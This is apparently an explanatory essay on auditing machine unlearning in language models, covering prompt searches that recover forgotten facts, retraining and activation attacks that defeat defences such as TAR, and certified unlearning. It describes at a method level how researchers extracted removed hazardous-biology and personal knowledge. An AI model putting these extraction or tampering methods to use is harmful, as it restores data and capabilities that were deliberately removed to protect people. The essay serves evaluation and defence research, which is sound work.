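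The formula gives no useful bound for a family with infinitely many ranges, but some of these families can still be sampled safely. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that samples of a fixed size can represent arbitrarily long adaptive streams if and only if the family is online learnable. Online learnability is defined by another game, in which an adversary presents items one at a time and a learner guesses whether each belongs to a set, then hears the correct answer. The family is online learnable if some learner, against any adversary, makes only negligibly more mistakes per round than the best set in the family as the number of rounds grows.

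The Littlestone dimension, which measures this, is the number of wrong guesses an adversary can force even when some set in the family fits all the answers. The sets "all numbers up to b" on the real line have a VC dimension of only 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because the adversary can keep halving the interval. If b has only a million possible values, the Littlestone dimension is 19. Alon and colleagues show that a sample size on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is again enough, where d is now the Littlestone dimension.

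They prove similar results for ε-nets, which more closely match an audit with no recoveries. A sample is an ε-net if it contains at least one item from every range that makes up at least a fraction ε of the stream. If the auditor's attacks formed an ε-net and none of them worked, S would make up less than a fraction ε of the stream.

These theorems support the average claim even when an adversary interferes with the sampling, but they don't establish the worst-case claim, so a sampled audit still doesn't guarantee safety against adaptive attackers. The adversary in the theorems tries to make the sample unrepresentative, and loses if the sample's frequencies are accurate to within ε. An attacker on a released model arrives after the sampling and can succeed even if the sample was representative. In the six-setting example, the sample can be accurate to within one percentage point for every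 range even though one combination in a million succeeds.

Blanc and colleagues give another reason to treat these problems separately. They study adversaries who corrupt data, either by changing the distribution before anyone samples from it or by changing the sample afterwards. Seeing the sample first can help an adversary greatly. For example, suppose a test accepts a large sample of coin tosses only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Slightly biasing the coin beforehand barely affects the chance of acceptance, but someone who sees the tosses and can alter a small share of them can decide whether the test accepts. Blanc and colleagues prove that seeing the sample gives essentially no advantage against the broad class of algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. An audit's recovery rate is also an average, and tampering with 1% of the results can move it by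 at most one percentage point, but an attacker who needs only one working prompt isn't trying to move the average.

Some of the theory does apply to monitoring after release. Suppose a provider logs every attempt to extract forgotten data from a hosted model and examines a random sample of the log. If the model stays the same, S is the only range that matters, so ln|R| is zero. By Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's formula, examining 738 attempts is then enough to estimate the share that succeeded to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. This holds however the attackers change their behaviour after seeing which attempts the provider examines. The estimate concerns attacks that people actually used, which is an advantage over D. But it covers only past attempts, and the provider can't log attacks on downloaded copies of the model.

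A second possible use is the case where the developer has seen the auditor's attacks. Counting possible models gave no bound there, but a bound would follow if the success sets of all models the developer could build belonged to a sufficiently simple family. Nobody has shown this for language models, and there is reason to doubt it. A developer who can block exact prompts can make S avoid any finite list of them, so the family has infinite VC dimension and even the non-adaptive guarantee fails.

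### Measured searches on unlearned models

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski et al., 2026) tested how much a search recovers from real unlearned models. For each forgotten question, one language model writes many altered versions, and the unlearned model answers them. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the true one. The first model then further alters the versions whose answers scored highest. The search runs for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts, and stops at the first success.

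Rybak and colleagues compared this with asking the original question once and with sampling up to 1,000 answers without refining the prompt. For each unlearning method, the table shows the share of 400 TOFU questions whose answers each approach recovered from small Llama models.

| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
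| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| IdkNLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

The IdkDPO model revealed none of the 400 answers when asked directly. An auditor who treated these questions as independent draws would report an upper bound of 0.75%. The search used other prompts and recovered 88 of the same 400 answers.

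These figures don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the search also varied the wording and could use about four times as many prompts as the repeated sampling. Its first round generated 1,500 versions of the question before scoring any of them, and Rybak and colleagues found that most distinct successes came in early rounds. A fairer comparison would have used 4,220 rewordings without feedback. There is some evidence that feedback helped. In a smaller test on SimNPO, many rounds with few rewrites each recovered 51% of answers, compared with 47.5% for few rounds with many rewrites each.

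The feedback also came from a judge that had the correct answers. The model that wrote the prompts was given the correct answer too, with instructions not to include it, but in one published example its prompt named the city that was part of the answer. The unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the original question, but the judge scored that reply at only 0.2 and didn't count it. An outsider trying to learn a forgotten fact doesn't have the answer, although they could develop prompts on facts they already know and then try them on others. How the tester found a prompt matters a lot for estimating what an outsider would achieve, but it doesn't matter for the worst-case claim, provided that the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

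Rybak and colleagues report no results for a model that never saw the data. In another of their successes, the model places the novels of the fictional author Rajeev Majumdar in South Asia, which it could have guessed from his name. The problem is worse for their multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the original questions was 21% to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the search raised it to between 31% and 93%. But the search counts a success as soon as any version of a question makes the correct option the most probable, and its instructions suggest adding keywords specific to the correct answer. It might therefore eventually succeed on a model with no relevant knowledge. Without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of the 93% is recovered knowledge.

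Still, the results show that ordinary scores do not reliably predict which model will best withstand a search. NPO and SimNPO scored nearly the same on the standard WMDP test, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU the order was reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used a similar search on a different Llama model, after unlearning 40 TOFU questions about two fictional authors. They grouped their prompts into eight suites, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and reworded the ones that failed. In their abstract, they report recovery rates of 72.8% to 84.3% alongside forget quality above 0.91, but the highest rate came from RMU, whose forget quality was 0.765. The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 had recovery rates of 72.8% to 75.3%.

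| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Recovery, average of eight suites | Recovery, best suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 95.0% |

Before unlearning, the average rate was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had achieved little. But the measure is lenient. An attempt counts as a recovery if the judge scores it above 0.2. When a person checked ten responses, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the seven responses that the judge had counted as recoveries were false. In one, the model invented occupations for an author's parents and received a score of 0.74. Two invented answers from the RMU model scored 0.19 and 0.21, on either side of the threshold, so RMU's 84.3% could include a fair number of fabrications. (Gupta and colleagues chose the ten responses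 deliberately to cover different cases, so they don't give an error rate.)

A control would have helped here as well. The natural one was the model trained without the forgotten data, which already existed because forget quality compares the unlearned model with it, but Gupta and colleagues don't report its recovery rate. A forget quality of 0.999 is also weaker evidence than it looks. In TOFU, forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the two models, so a high value means only that the test, run here on 40 questions, didn't find one.

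Simple questions were also enough to get high recovery rates. The suite of direct questions, which do little more than ask for a full factual answer, reached 77.5% to 82.5%. For three of the four methods, this was higher than the average over all eight suites. The paper gives no rate for the original English questions under the same judge, so it doesn't show how much the search added.

The last column of the table does show the benefit of choosing after seeing the results. Picking the best suite for each model gives a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the average from picking at random. Some of that gain is luck, because with 40 questions each one is worth 2.5 points. The best suite differs between models. Completing a partial text worked best on RMU, at 95%, but was below average for AltPO. An attacker can do better still by choosing a suite for each question. *Obfuscated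 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the most successful attack on each item, then averaging over items. The result can't be lower than the rate for the best single suite.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. The attacker sees only the model's text, has no answer key, and tries to discover which questions the provider made the model forget, without necessarily getting the answers. Many unlearning methods train a model to refuse such questions, so an unusual refusal is a clue. The guided search chooses each query using running estimates of how suspicious each name is and how informative each type of question is.

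Every search method had the same query limit. On PISTOL, a benchmark about relations between pairs of entities, the limit was 1,000 out of 18,216 possible queries. Random search identified the forgotten pair in 30% of runs, and guided search identified it in all runs. On TOFU, with 5,000 out of about 804,000 possible queries, the figures were 19% and 100%. The guided search on TOFU also used a condensed list of question types, so the difference there may not come from guidance alone. Random search queried the forgotten author in every TOFU run but usually failed to identify them, because a single refusal is weak evidence. The guided search did better by querying suspicious names again.

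Unlearning itself had created this feedback. After NPO on PISTOL, the model's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. An audit that counts only recovered answers would record nothing. If the question links a named patient to a particular treatment, the question may be the secret. (The reconstructed lists also contained false leads. Across the three benchmarks, about a third or more of the questions on them weren't in the forget set.)

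Feedback doesn't help an attacker who uses it badly. Au and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which keeps querying whichever candidate has produced the strongest refusal so far. It tends to get stuck on names that the model refuses to discuss but that were never targets of unlearning. On PISTOL it did no better than random search, and on a third benchmark, DUSK, it was right in 41% of runs, compared with 85% for random search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that an adaptive attack may be badly designed if it barely improves on one that ignores the defence. An auditor who had tried only the greedy search on PISTOL might have concluded that feedback was useless, even though the guided search succeeded every time on the same models.

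## What happened when testers used attacks the first audit had left out

The searches by Rybak, Gupta, Au and their colleagues all used only prompts. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can also change the model itself, and an auditor who tests only prompts leaves such attacks out of D. Some researchers have measured how much this matters by attacking the same unlearned models both ways. Others have retested defences that did well in their developers' tests, using different attacks or more runs of the same ones. Most of them recovered much more than the first tests had, but in one recent study new kinds of query recovered almost nothing extra.

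### Prompt attacks and tampering attacks on the same models

In the study mentioned earlier, Che and colleagues made the largest comparison, testing 11 attacks on each of 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology. Five attacks change only the input. The other six are tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activations. Two of these perturb the activations while the model runs, one deletes weights, and three retrain the model, either on harmless Wikipedia text or on biology papers. They measured success by the model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 25%.

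Every attack had to be universal, meaning that the same attack applied to all the questions. A single attack can't contain hundreds of different answers, so it couldn't steer the model towards the correct option for each question, as Rybak's WMDP search could.

For each of the eight unlearning methods, the table shows the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
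|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Che and colleagues chose the checkpoints with an "unlearning score":

(drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 25%).

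A model scores 1 if it can only guess on biology questions but loses no other ability. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to divert its internal processing of dangerous topics, scored highest, at 0.96. The strongest of the five input attacks raised its biology accuracy by only two points, but the strongest tampering attack raised it by 40.

Suppose an auditor counts an attack as a recovery if it raises accuracy by at least 10 points. With the five input attacks alone, the auditor would find a recovery on just one of the eight unlearned models in the table, the ELM model. With the six tampering attacks, the auditor would find one on seven of the eight. The exception is TAR, with a gain of eight points. (It is a marginal exception, because Che and colleagues also write that one retraining attack on TAR gained more than 10.)

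The methods also ranked differently under input attacks than under tampering. RMU did worse than representation rerouting against prompts (34% compared with 28%) but better against tampering (57% compared with 66%).

These recoveries took little data or training. The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 gradient steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. They still recovered more than 30 points of accuracy for every method that had left the model working well. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

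Retraining on biology papers can add knowledge as well as recover it. One step on 64 examples seems unlikely to teach a model enough to gain 25 points, but neither this study nor Rybak's has a control model that never learned the material.

Che and colleagues found that three components account for 89% of the variation in attack success. The largest component mainly separates the two retraining attacks that use biology papers from the other nine attacks, so an auditor who used only prompts would miss the most important difference between the attacks. Even a few well-chosen attacks might not be enough, because the three components describe only the 11 attacks in the study, and a twelfth could behave differently from all of them.

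The tampering column is relevant only if attackers can modify the model. If a provider publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the 66% figure is a better guide to representation rerouting than the 28% figure. If the provider hosts the model and doesn't offer retraining, attackers can't use these methods unless the weights leak.

### The history of TAR

The developers of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) designed it to withstand retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary unlearning step. They then simulate many short retraining attacks and adjust the weights so that the model still lacks the knowledge after each attack. Formally, they look for weights θ that minimise

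λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, L_retain is low if the unattacked model keeps its other abilities, and the two λs weight these losses. E is an average over attacks drawn from a training set. TAR therefore trains a model to do well on average against a chosen distribution, much as a sampled audit measures the average recovery rate under D. A rare attack that works perfectly adds little to this average.

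The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of retraining, based on tests with 28 "adversaries", most of them variations on ordinary retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used only retraining attacks, since neither defence was claimed to stop anything else.

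The testers first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

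All the original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so there is no sign that the first team measured anything incorrectly. It had seen too few runs, and may also have been lucky. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a single run fails with probability 70%, and five independent runs all fail with probability 17%. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the attack as often as they like and keep the best result.

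The next attack that Qi and colleagues tried also used retraining, which an auditor's report would already have listed as "tested". They looked at how the training loss changed during the failed attacks and saw that the defence made the first few steps unstable. They then chose a training schedule that avoided the instability, and reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy. This attack was adaptive because they designed it around the defence, although they changed only a few training settings.

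They also retrained the TAR model on its retain set, the material that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. Accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered, which suggests that unlearning had not removed the knowledge. This is better evidence than retraining on the forget set, but it is not conclusive because the retain set also consists of biology papers. For RepNoise, which aims to remove a model's ability to answer harmful questions, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of that ability.

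Testers could recover knowledge without any retraining by asking questions in a different format. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, where the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or another language model read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. A second TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and a model that produces nonsense can pass many recovery tests. It also scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original model.

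Qi and colleagues also criticise the average over the 28 adversaries. Twenty of them used the same approach on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by training a small number of added weights, and LoRA largely defeated TAR. The first paper had reported those results but put the overall average in its main table. If only those two attacks had worked, the average recovery rate would be 2/28, or about 7%, but an attacker who used only those two would succeed every time. (This attacker's density ratio is 14, and 14 × 2/28 = 100%.) Qi and colleagues recommend emphasising the worst case and accounting for clusters of similar attacks, which is the purpose of the design effect.

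Tamirisa and colleagues later found two mistakes of their own. One of their retain datasets had contained a lot of forget-set material. A software library had also been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed the seed error, results at 1,000 steps varied considerably from run to run, while results at 500 steps remained consistent.

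The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Against 26 adversaries, most of which use 500 steps, the TAR model averages 35.2% accuracy on the biology questions. The undefended model scores 70.5%, and four other unlearning methods average between 61% and 66% under the same attacks. This is a large improvement in the average, but TAR also reduces general-knowledge accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%.

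The average does not show how many attacks still work. Before any attack, the TAR model scores 28.1%. If 22 of the 26 adversaries had no effect and the other four restored the original 70.5%, the average would be 34.6%, almost the same as the reported figure. The true results are less extreme, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that robustness varies for LoRA-type attacks and for some learning rates outside the training distribution. They warn that this shows TAR is sensitive to which adversaries it samples in training.

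TAR's developers tested an attack that retrains the model first on the retain set and then on hazardous biology text. When TAR's training left this attack out, the attack raised accuracy to 58.7%. When the developers had anticipated the attack and included a shorter version of it in training, accuracy after the attack was 29.7%, which is 29 points lower.

In the same experiment, including the attack in TAR's training reduced the average over all 26 adversaries from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 use this two-stage method, and TAR's improvement against them accounts for just over two of those 9.7 points. Its results against the other 24 must have improved by about eight points on average, so the protection extended to other attacks. But the developers had added this attack to the training because it broke earlier versions, and they had added some of the test adversaries for the same reason,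 so they were partly testing TAR on attacks they had already designed it to resist.

This also helps explain why TAR did so well in Che and colleagues' table. Their retraining attacks stopped after 16 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000. The TAR models may not have been the same, but a defence that holds for a few hundred steps would survive 16.

### Tuning the attack to each model

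Qi and colleagues found better settings for their attack by studying TAR closely. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for settings. It tested 21 open-weight models with nine tampering attacks, using a 40-trial search for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and attack. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%, which excluded attacks that simply broke the model.

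The benchmark measures whether a tampered model will answer harmful requests, not whether it regains forgotten facts. It scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. On each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached an average score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. For one of these, CRL, the strongest attack reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the strongest attack's score by 0.12, but even before any attack it had cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18.

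In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues weakened one of their attacks by using fewer training steps and very little harmful data, and tuned two defences against the weakened version. On the Qwen3-8B model, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

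An auditor who sampled only from the weaker attacks could have run hundreds of them on the Booster model and found very little. The resulting bound could be accurate for attacks of that strength, but it would not apply to an attacker who trained for longer on more harmful data.

Hossain and colleagues see this as a widespread problem. They cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which observed that developers of tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while other researchers' tests found that the best current defences resist only several hundred. TAR's developers, for example, reduced their claim from 5,000 steps to hundreds after the re-evaluation. However, step counts are only a rough measure of attack strength. Qi and colleagues changed the outcome without changing the number of steps, by using a different random seed or training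 schedule.

Even a defence that stopped all retraining could leave a model open to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations instead, with far fewer resources.

### When new kinds of query recovered little

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They removed four topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship, from each of three language models.

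Each topic has 25 facts. Each fact has a direct question, a reverse question that gives the fact and asks which topic it belongs to, and an indirect question that identifies the topic only through clues. Each question has 15 rewordings. A fact counts as recovered if any of the roughly 45 replies reveals it.

They then added queries in French and Spanish, role-playing prompts and other jailbreak formats. None of these had appeared in the models' training, and the researchers hadn't used them when choosing their settings. The table shows the share of facts recovered from two of the models before and after they added these prompts.

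| Unlearning method | Llama, ordinary queries | Llama, with new queries | Ministral, ordinary queries | Ministral, with new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95% | 96% | 88% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| JensUn | 14% | 16% | 4% | 5% |
| NPO | 29% | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| PDU | 33% | 35% | 15% | 17% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

With 100 facts, each percentage point is one fact. The new queries recovered at most two additional facts from any unlearned model, including the third one. An auditor's estimate from the ordinary queries alone would have been almost exactly right for the new ones too. Even in the NPO version of Llama, where 71 facts were still hidden after the ordinary queries, the new ones recovered none of them.

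How impressive this is depends on how different the new queries were. They use another language or an unusual framing but still ask for the same fact. The models had learned to withhold that fact under many wordings, so a translation may have been quite close to their training data, even though it shares few words with it.

Other results in the same paper show that unlearning can fail badly on questions less like the training questions. For one topic, the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues compared two ways of training a Llama model. One used only direct questions about the facts to be forgotten. The other used their full training set, which adds reverse questions, rewordings and a more varied retain set. The table shows the share of the 25 facts recovered by direct questions and by all three question types.

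| Unlearning method | Simple training, direct questions | Simple training, all questions | Full training, direct questions | Full training, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 8% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

An audit that used only direct questions on the simply trained RMU model would have recovered one fact out of 25, but the other two types of question brought the total to all 25. For NPO, the total rose from four facts to 24. With the full training, NPO's total fell to three, so most of this weakness disappeared once the training covered more kinds of question. TAR showed the same pattern when its developers added the two-stage attack to its training. (The full training differs in several ways, so the reverse questions may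 not deserve all the credit.)

Even after full training, the questions still recovered everything from the RMU model, so new queries could not have recovered more. Peleg and colleagues tested French, role-playing and jailbreak queries only on the five methods that had performed best, which excluded RMU. The increase of zero to two points therefore comes from methods that had already done relatively well on a varied set of questions.

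Peleg and colleagues describe the new queries by type and don't mention a search like Rybak's, which revised queries after reading the model's replies. They did test whether further training brings the facts back. In one experiment they removed the four topics one after another, and after the last removal the JensUn++ version of Llama still revealed nothing about the first three. They also retrained the models on retain-set questions, and JensUn++ leaked the least of the methods they tested. But they did not try a retraining schedule designed to defeat JensUn++, the kind of attack that undid TAR.

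The sample is also small. JensUn++ on Llama concealed 97 facts from the ordinary queries, and the new queries recovered none of them. If those were 97 independent trials, the upper bound on the chance of a further recovery would be about 3%. But the facts come from only four topics, so the uncertainty about a fifth topic is greater. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have blind spots, although the new queries didn't reveal any.

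### The gap for a model that nobody has re-tested

Che and colleagues tested a rule for predicting the results of attacks an auditor can't run, in cases where the attacker can only use prompts. Retraining is usually more powerful than prompting, so an auditor might retrain the model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what any prompt could achieve.

The rule worked well on the original attacks. The better of the two retraining attacks that used biology papers matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who had built the unlearned models. Retraining matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65. Tampering results also correlated less strongly with results from the secret attack than with results from the other five.

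The estimate was therefore too low for one model with familiar attacks and for five with an unfamiliar attack. That's still a good record, but it's hard to infer an error rate for other models from it because the 65 models are so closely related. The rule also doesn't help when the weights are published, because retraining is then one of the attacks the auditor needs to worry about.

Adding a fixed safety margin to the input-attack results would work less well. In Che and colleagues' table, the difference between the best input attack and the best tampering attack ranges from seven points for TAR to 40 for GradDiff. The unlearning methods in the table all removed the same kind of knowledge from the same model and faced the same 11 attacks. Other models, topics and attacks could easily produce differences outside that range.

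The published comparisons probably don't represent unlearned models in general either. Researchers tend to re-test defences whose developers made strong claims, and a paper that breaks one is more interesting than one that fails to. The same selection may affect results outside unlearning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, reports that attacks tailored to the defence broke most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Such results show that a defence can do well in its developers' tests and still fail badly in someone else's, but not how often this happens among defences that nobody has re-tested.

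The size of the gap also depends on how hard the second tester tries. Che and colleagues brought a TAR model to 36% with 16 steps of retraining, seven points above the best prompt. Qi and colleagues brought a TAR model above 60% with 1,000 steps and several attempts. A model that only its developer has attacked may have such a gap too, but none of these studies provides a number that an auditor could add to the developer's figure to account for it.

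## Guarantees that hold for every attacker

Testing some attacks doesn't show how an untested one would perform, so a provider may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing, such as certified unlearning. The provider proves that the unlearned model is statistically close to a model that never saw the forget set, which means no attack can do much better on the unlearned model than on the other. The proof needs no attack distribution D because it doesn't depend on which attack is used.

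### One inequality for every test

Training and unlearning involve random choices, such as the order of the data and any noise the provider adds, so repeating the whole procedure gives a different model each time. Let U be the random model that results from training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set. Let R be the random model that results from a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. In the definition that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, the unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set E of possible models,

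Pr[U ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ E] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with U and R swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, U and R have the same distribution, as they do when the provider simply retrains from scratch. Larger values allow a larger difference.

The inequality covers every attacker because it holds for every set E. Take the adaptive attacker from earlier, who follows some rule g. The rule may query the model a million times, change the attack after each reply, read the weights or retrain the model. It will end up recovering the knowledge from some models and failing on others. (If the attacker tosses coins, fix the tosses in advance and average over them at the end.) Let E be the set of models on which the rule succeeds. Then

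chance of success on U ≤ e^ε · (chance of success on R) + δ.

No computation on the released model can distinguish U from R better than the certificate allows, which privacy researchers call the post-processing property. This includes the tampering attacks that defeated many language-model defences, since retraining a copy of the model is also a computation on it. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who has read an audit report, if the auditor produced it from the released model alone.

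The attacker in the earlier example, who always won by finding the one attack that worked out of 100, also follows such a rule. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, a rule that always works on the unlearned model must also work on at least 61% of models that never saw the data.

The argument has the same form as the density-ratio bound, with e^ε in place of M, but the ratio compares two distributions over models. The provider designs the unlearning procedure and can add noise until this ratio is small enough, whereas an auditor can't control M.

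Now suppose that someone uses a test to decide whether the model was trained on the forget set. If the test wrongly says "yes" about a retrained model with probability f, it can correctly say "yes" about the unlearned model with probability at most

e^ε · f + δ.

With f = 1% and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 1.6% plus δ, so the test is barely better than guessing. With ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, which allows anything. (Using the swapped inequality as well lowers the limit to 99.3%, which is not much of an improvement.)

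The same ε gives more protection to a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose an attacker has one chance in 10 million of getting a seven-digit telephone number out of a retrained model. With ε = 5, the chance with the unlearned model is still at most about 15 in a million, plus δ. For secrets like this, δ can matter more than ε. A δ of one in 100,000 adds another 10 in a million to the bound, whatever ε is.

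### What the provider has to prove

The simplest way to get a certificate is to add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. This works if the provider can prove that, before the noise is added, the unlearned model's parameters lie within a distance Δ of the retrained model's. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.7Δ per parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the full noise vector then has a length of about 3,700Δ, so the method is practical only if Δ is tiny.

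To bound Δ, the provider has to know how much the removed data could have changed the model. This is much easier if the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) makes the typical assumptions that the loss is strongly convex and that the loss and its first and second derivatives all change at limited rates. Removing a few records then moves the bottom of the bowl only slightly, and the provider can estimate the new minimum with a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss.

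The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and a small change to the data may send training into a different one. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common repair called damping, which adds a constant to the measured curvature so that the Newton step is at least well defined. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theoretical works it cites assume convexity. According to the paper, its own proof should extend to some other losses if removing the data leaves the minimum in the same valley. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (July 2026) still uses regression with linear models as its working example.

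Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with proofs for non-convex losses. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes several approaches, including noisy gradient descent and approximate Newton updates. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), the earlier proofs require the provider to set the noise based on how sharply the loss can bend, which is hard to compute for a modern network.

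Koloskova and colleagues avoid this requirement with a method called model clipping. The provider repeatedly shrinks the parameters until they fit inside a small ball, adding noise each time, then trains the model on the retain set. This final training can't bring back the forgotten data because it uses only retained data.

The noise can be very large. For a target of ε = 1 on a small image classifier, Sarmasarkar and colleagues shrank the parameters from a ball of radius 30 to one of radius 0.2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 40 steps. The network they describe has about 270,000 parameters, so the noise in a single step has a length of about 50. Little of the original model can remain after this, and the method starts to resemble retraining, although it still takes less computation, with 50 passes over the data instead of 400.

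Other methods require the provider to prepare before anyone asks for a deletion. In rewind-to-delete, by Mu and Klabjan, the provider returns to a checkpoint saved during training, continues from there on the retain set alone, and adds noise at the end. The proof assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which is rare in practice. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a model this way on a 100-class task, it reached about 4% accuracy.

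A certificate also describes a procedure. The probabilities in the definition come from the provider's random choices, so an outsider with one finished model can't check whether the provider added the required noise or followed the procedure at all.

### What a retrained model still reveals

The certificate limits how much better an attack does on U than on R, but R may reveal quite a lot. If the retain set contains a second copy of a forgotten telephone number, retraining won't remove the number. A model can also infer facts that weren't in its training data, such as a former employee's email address when all the colleagues' addresses have the form firstname.lastname. If an attack extracts a fact from retrained models 30% of the time, a certificate with ε = 0.5 allows it to succeed up to about 49% of the time on the unlearned model. If the attack always works on retrained models, even ε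 = 0 allows it to always work on the unlearned model.

This may be the right comparison for a person who wants their own records removed, since the provider has undone the effect of using them. It's less suitable for removing a capability. If a provider deletes a thousand papers on hazardous biology, a retrained model may still learn enough from textbooks and other papers to answer the same questions. Europe's standard for anonymous models depends on how likely it is that personal data can be extracted, so it would also require evidence about R.

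### Deletion requests that respond to the model

The definition covers every forget set, but many proofs assume that people choose what to delete without seeing anything that depends on the random choices made in training. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that this assumption is often unrealistic, because people may request deletion in response to what a model reveals about them. For example, if a researcher publishes an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are likely to ask for deletion.

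Their main example is SISA, which splits the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the models whose shards contain it. If people choose their deletion requests in advance, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining, so ε and δ are both zero.

Suppose the dataset contains two copies of every example and SISA splits it into three shards. Each model memorises its shard and gives no answer for anything else. The vote is correct if two of the three models give the right answer, which requires the two copies to be in different shards. This happens for about two-thirds of the examples.

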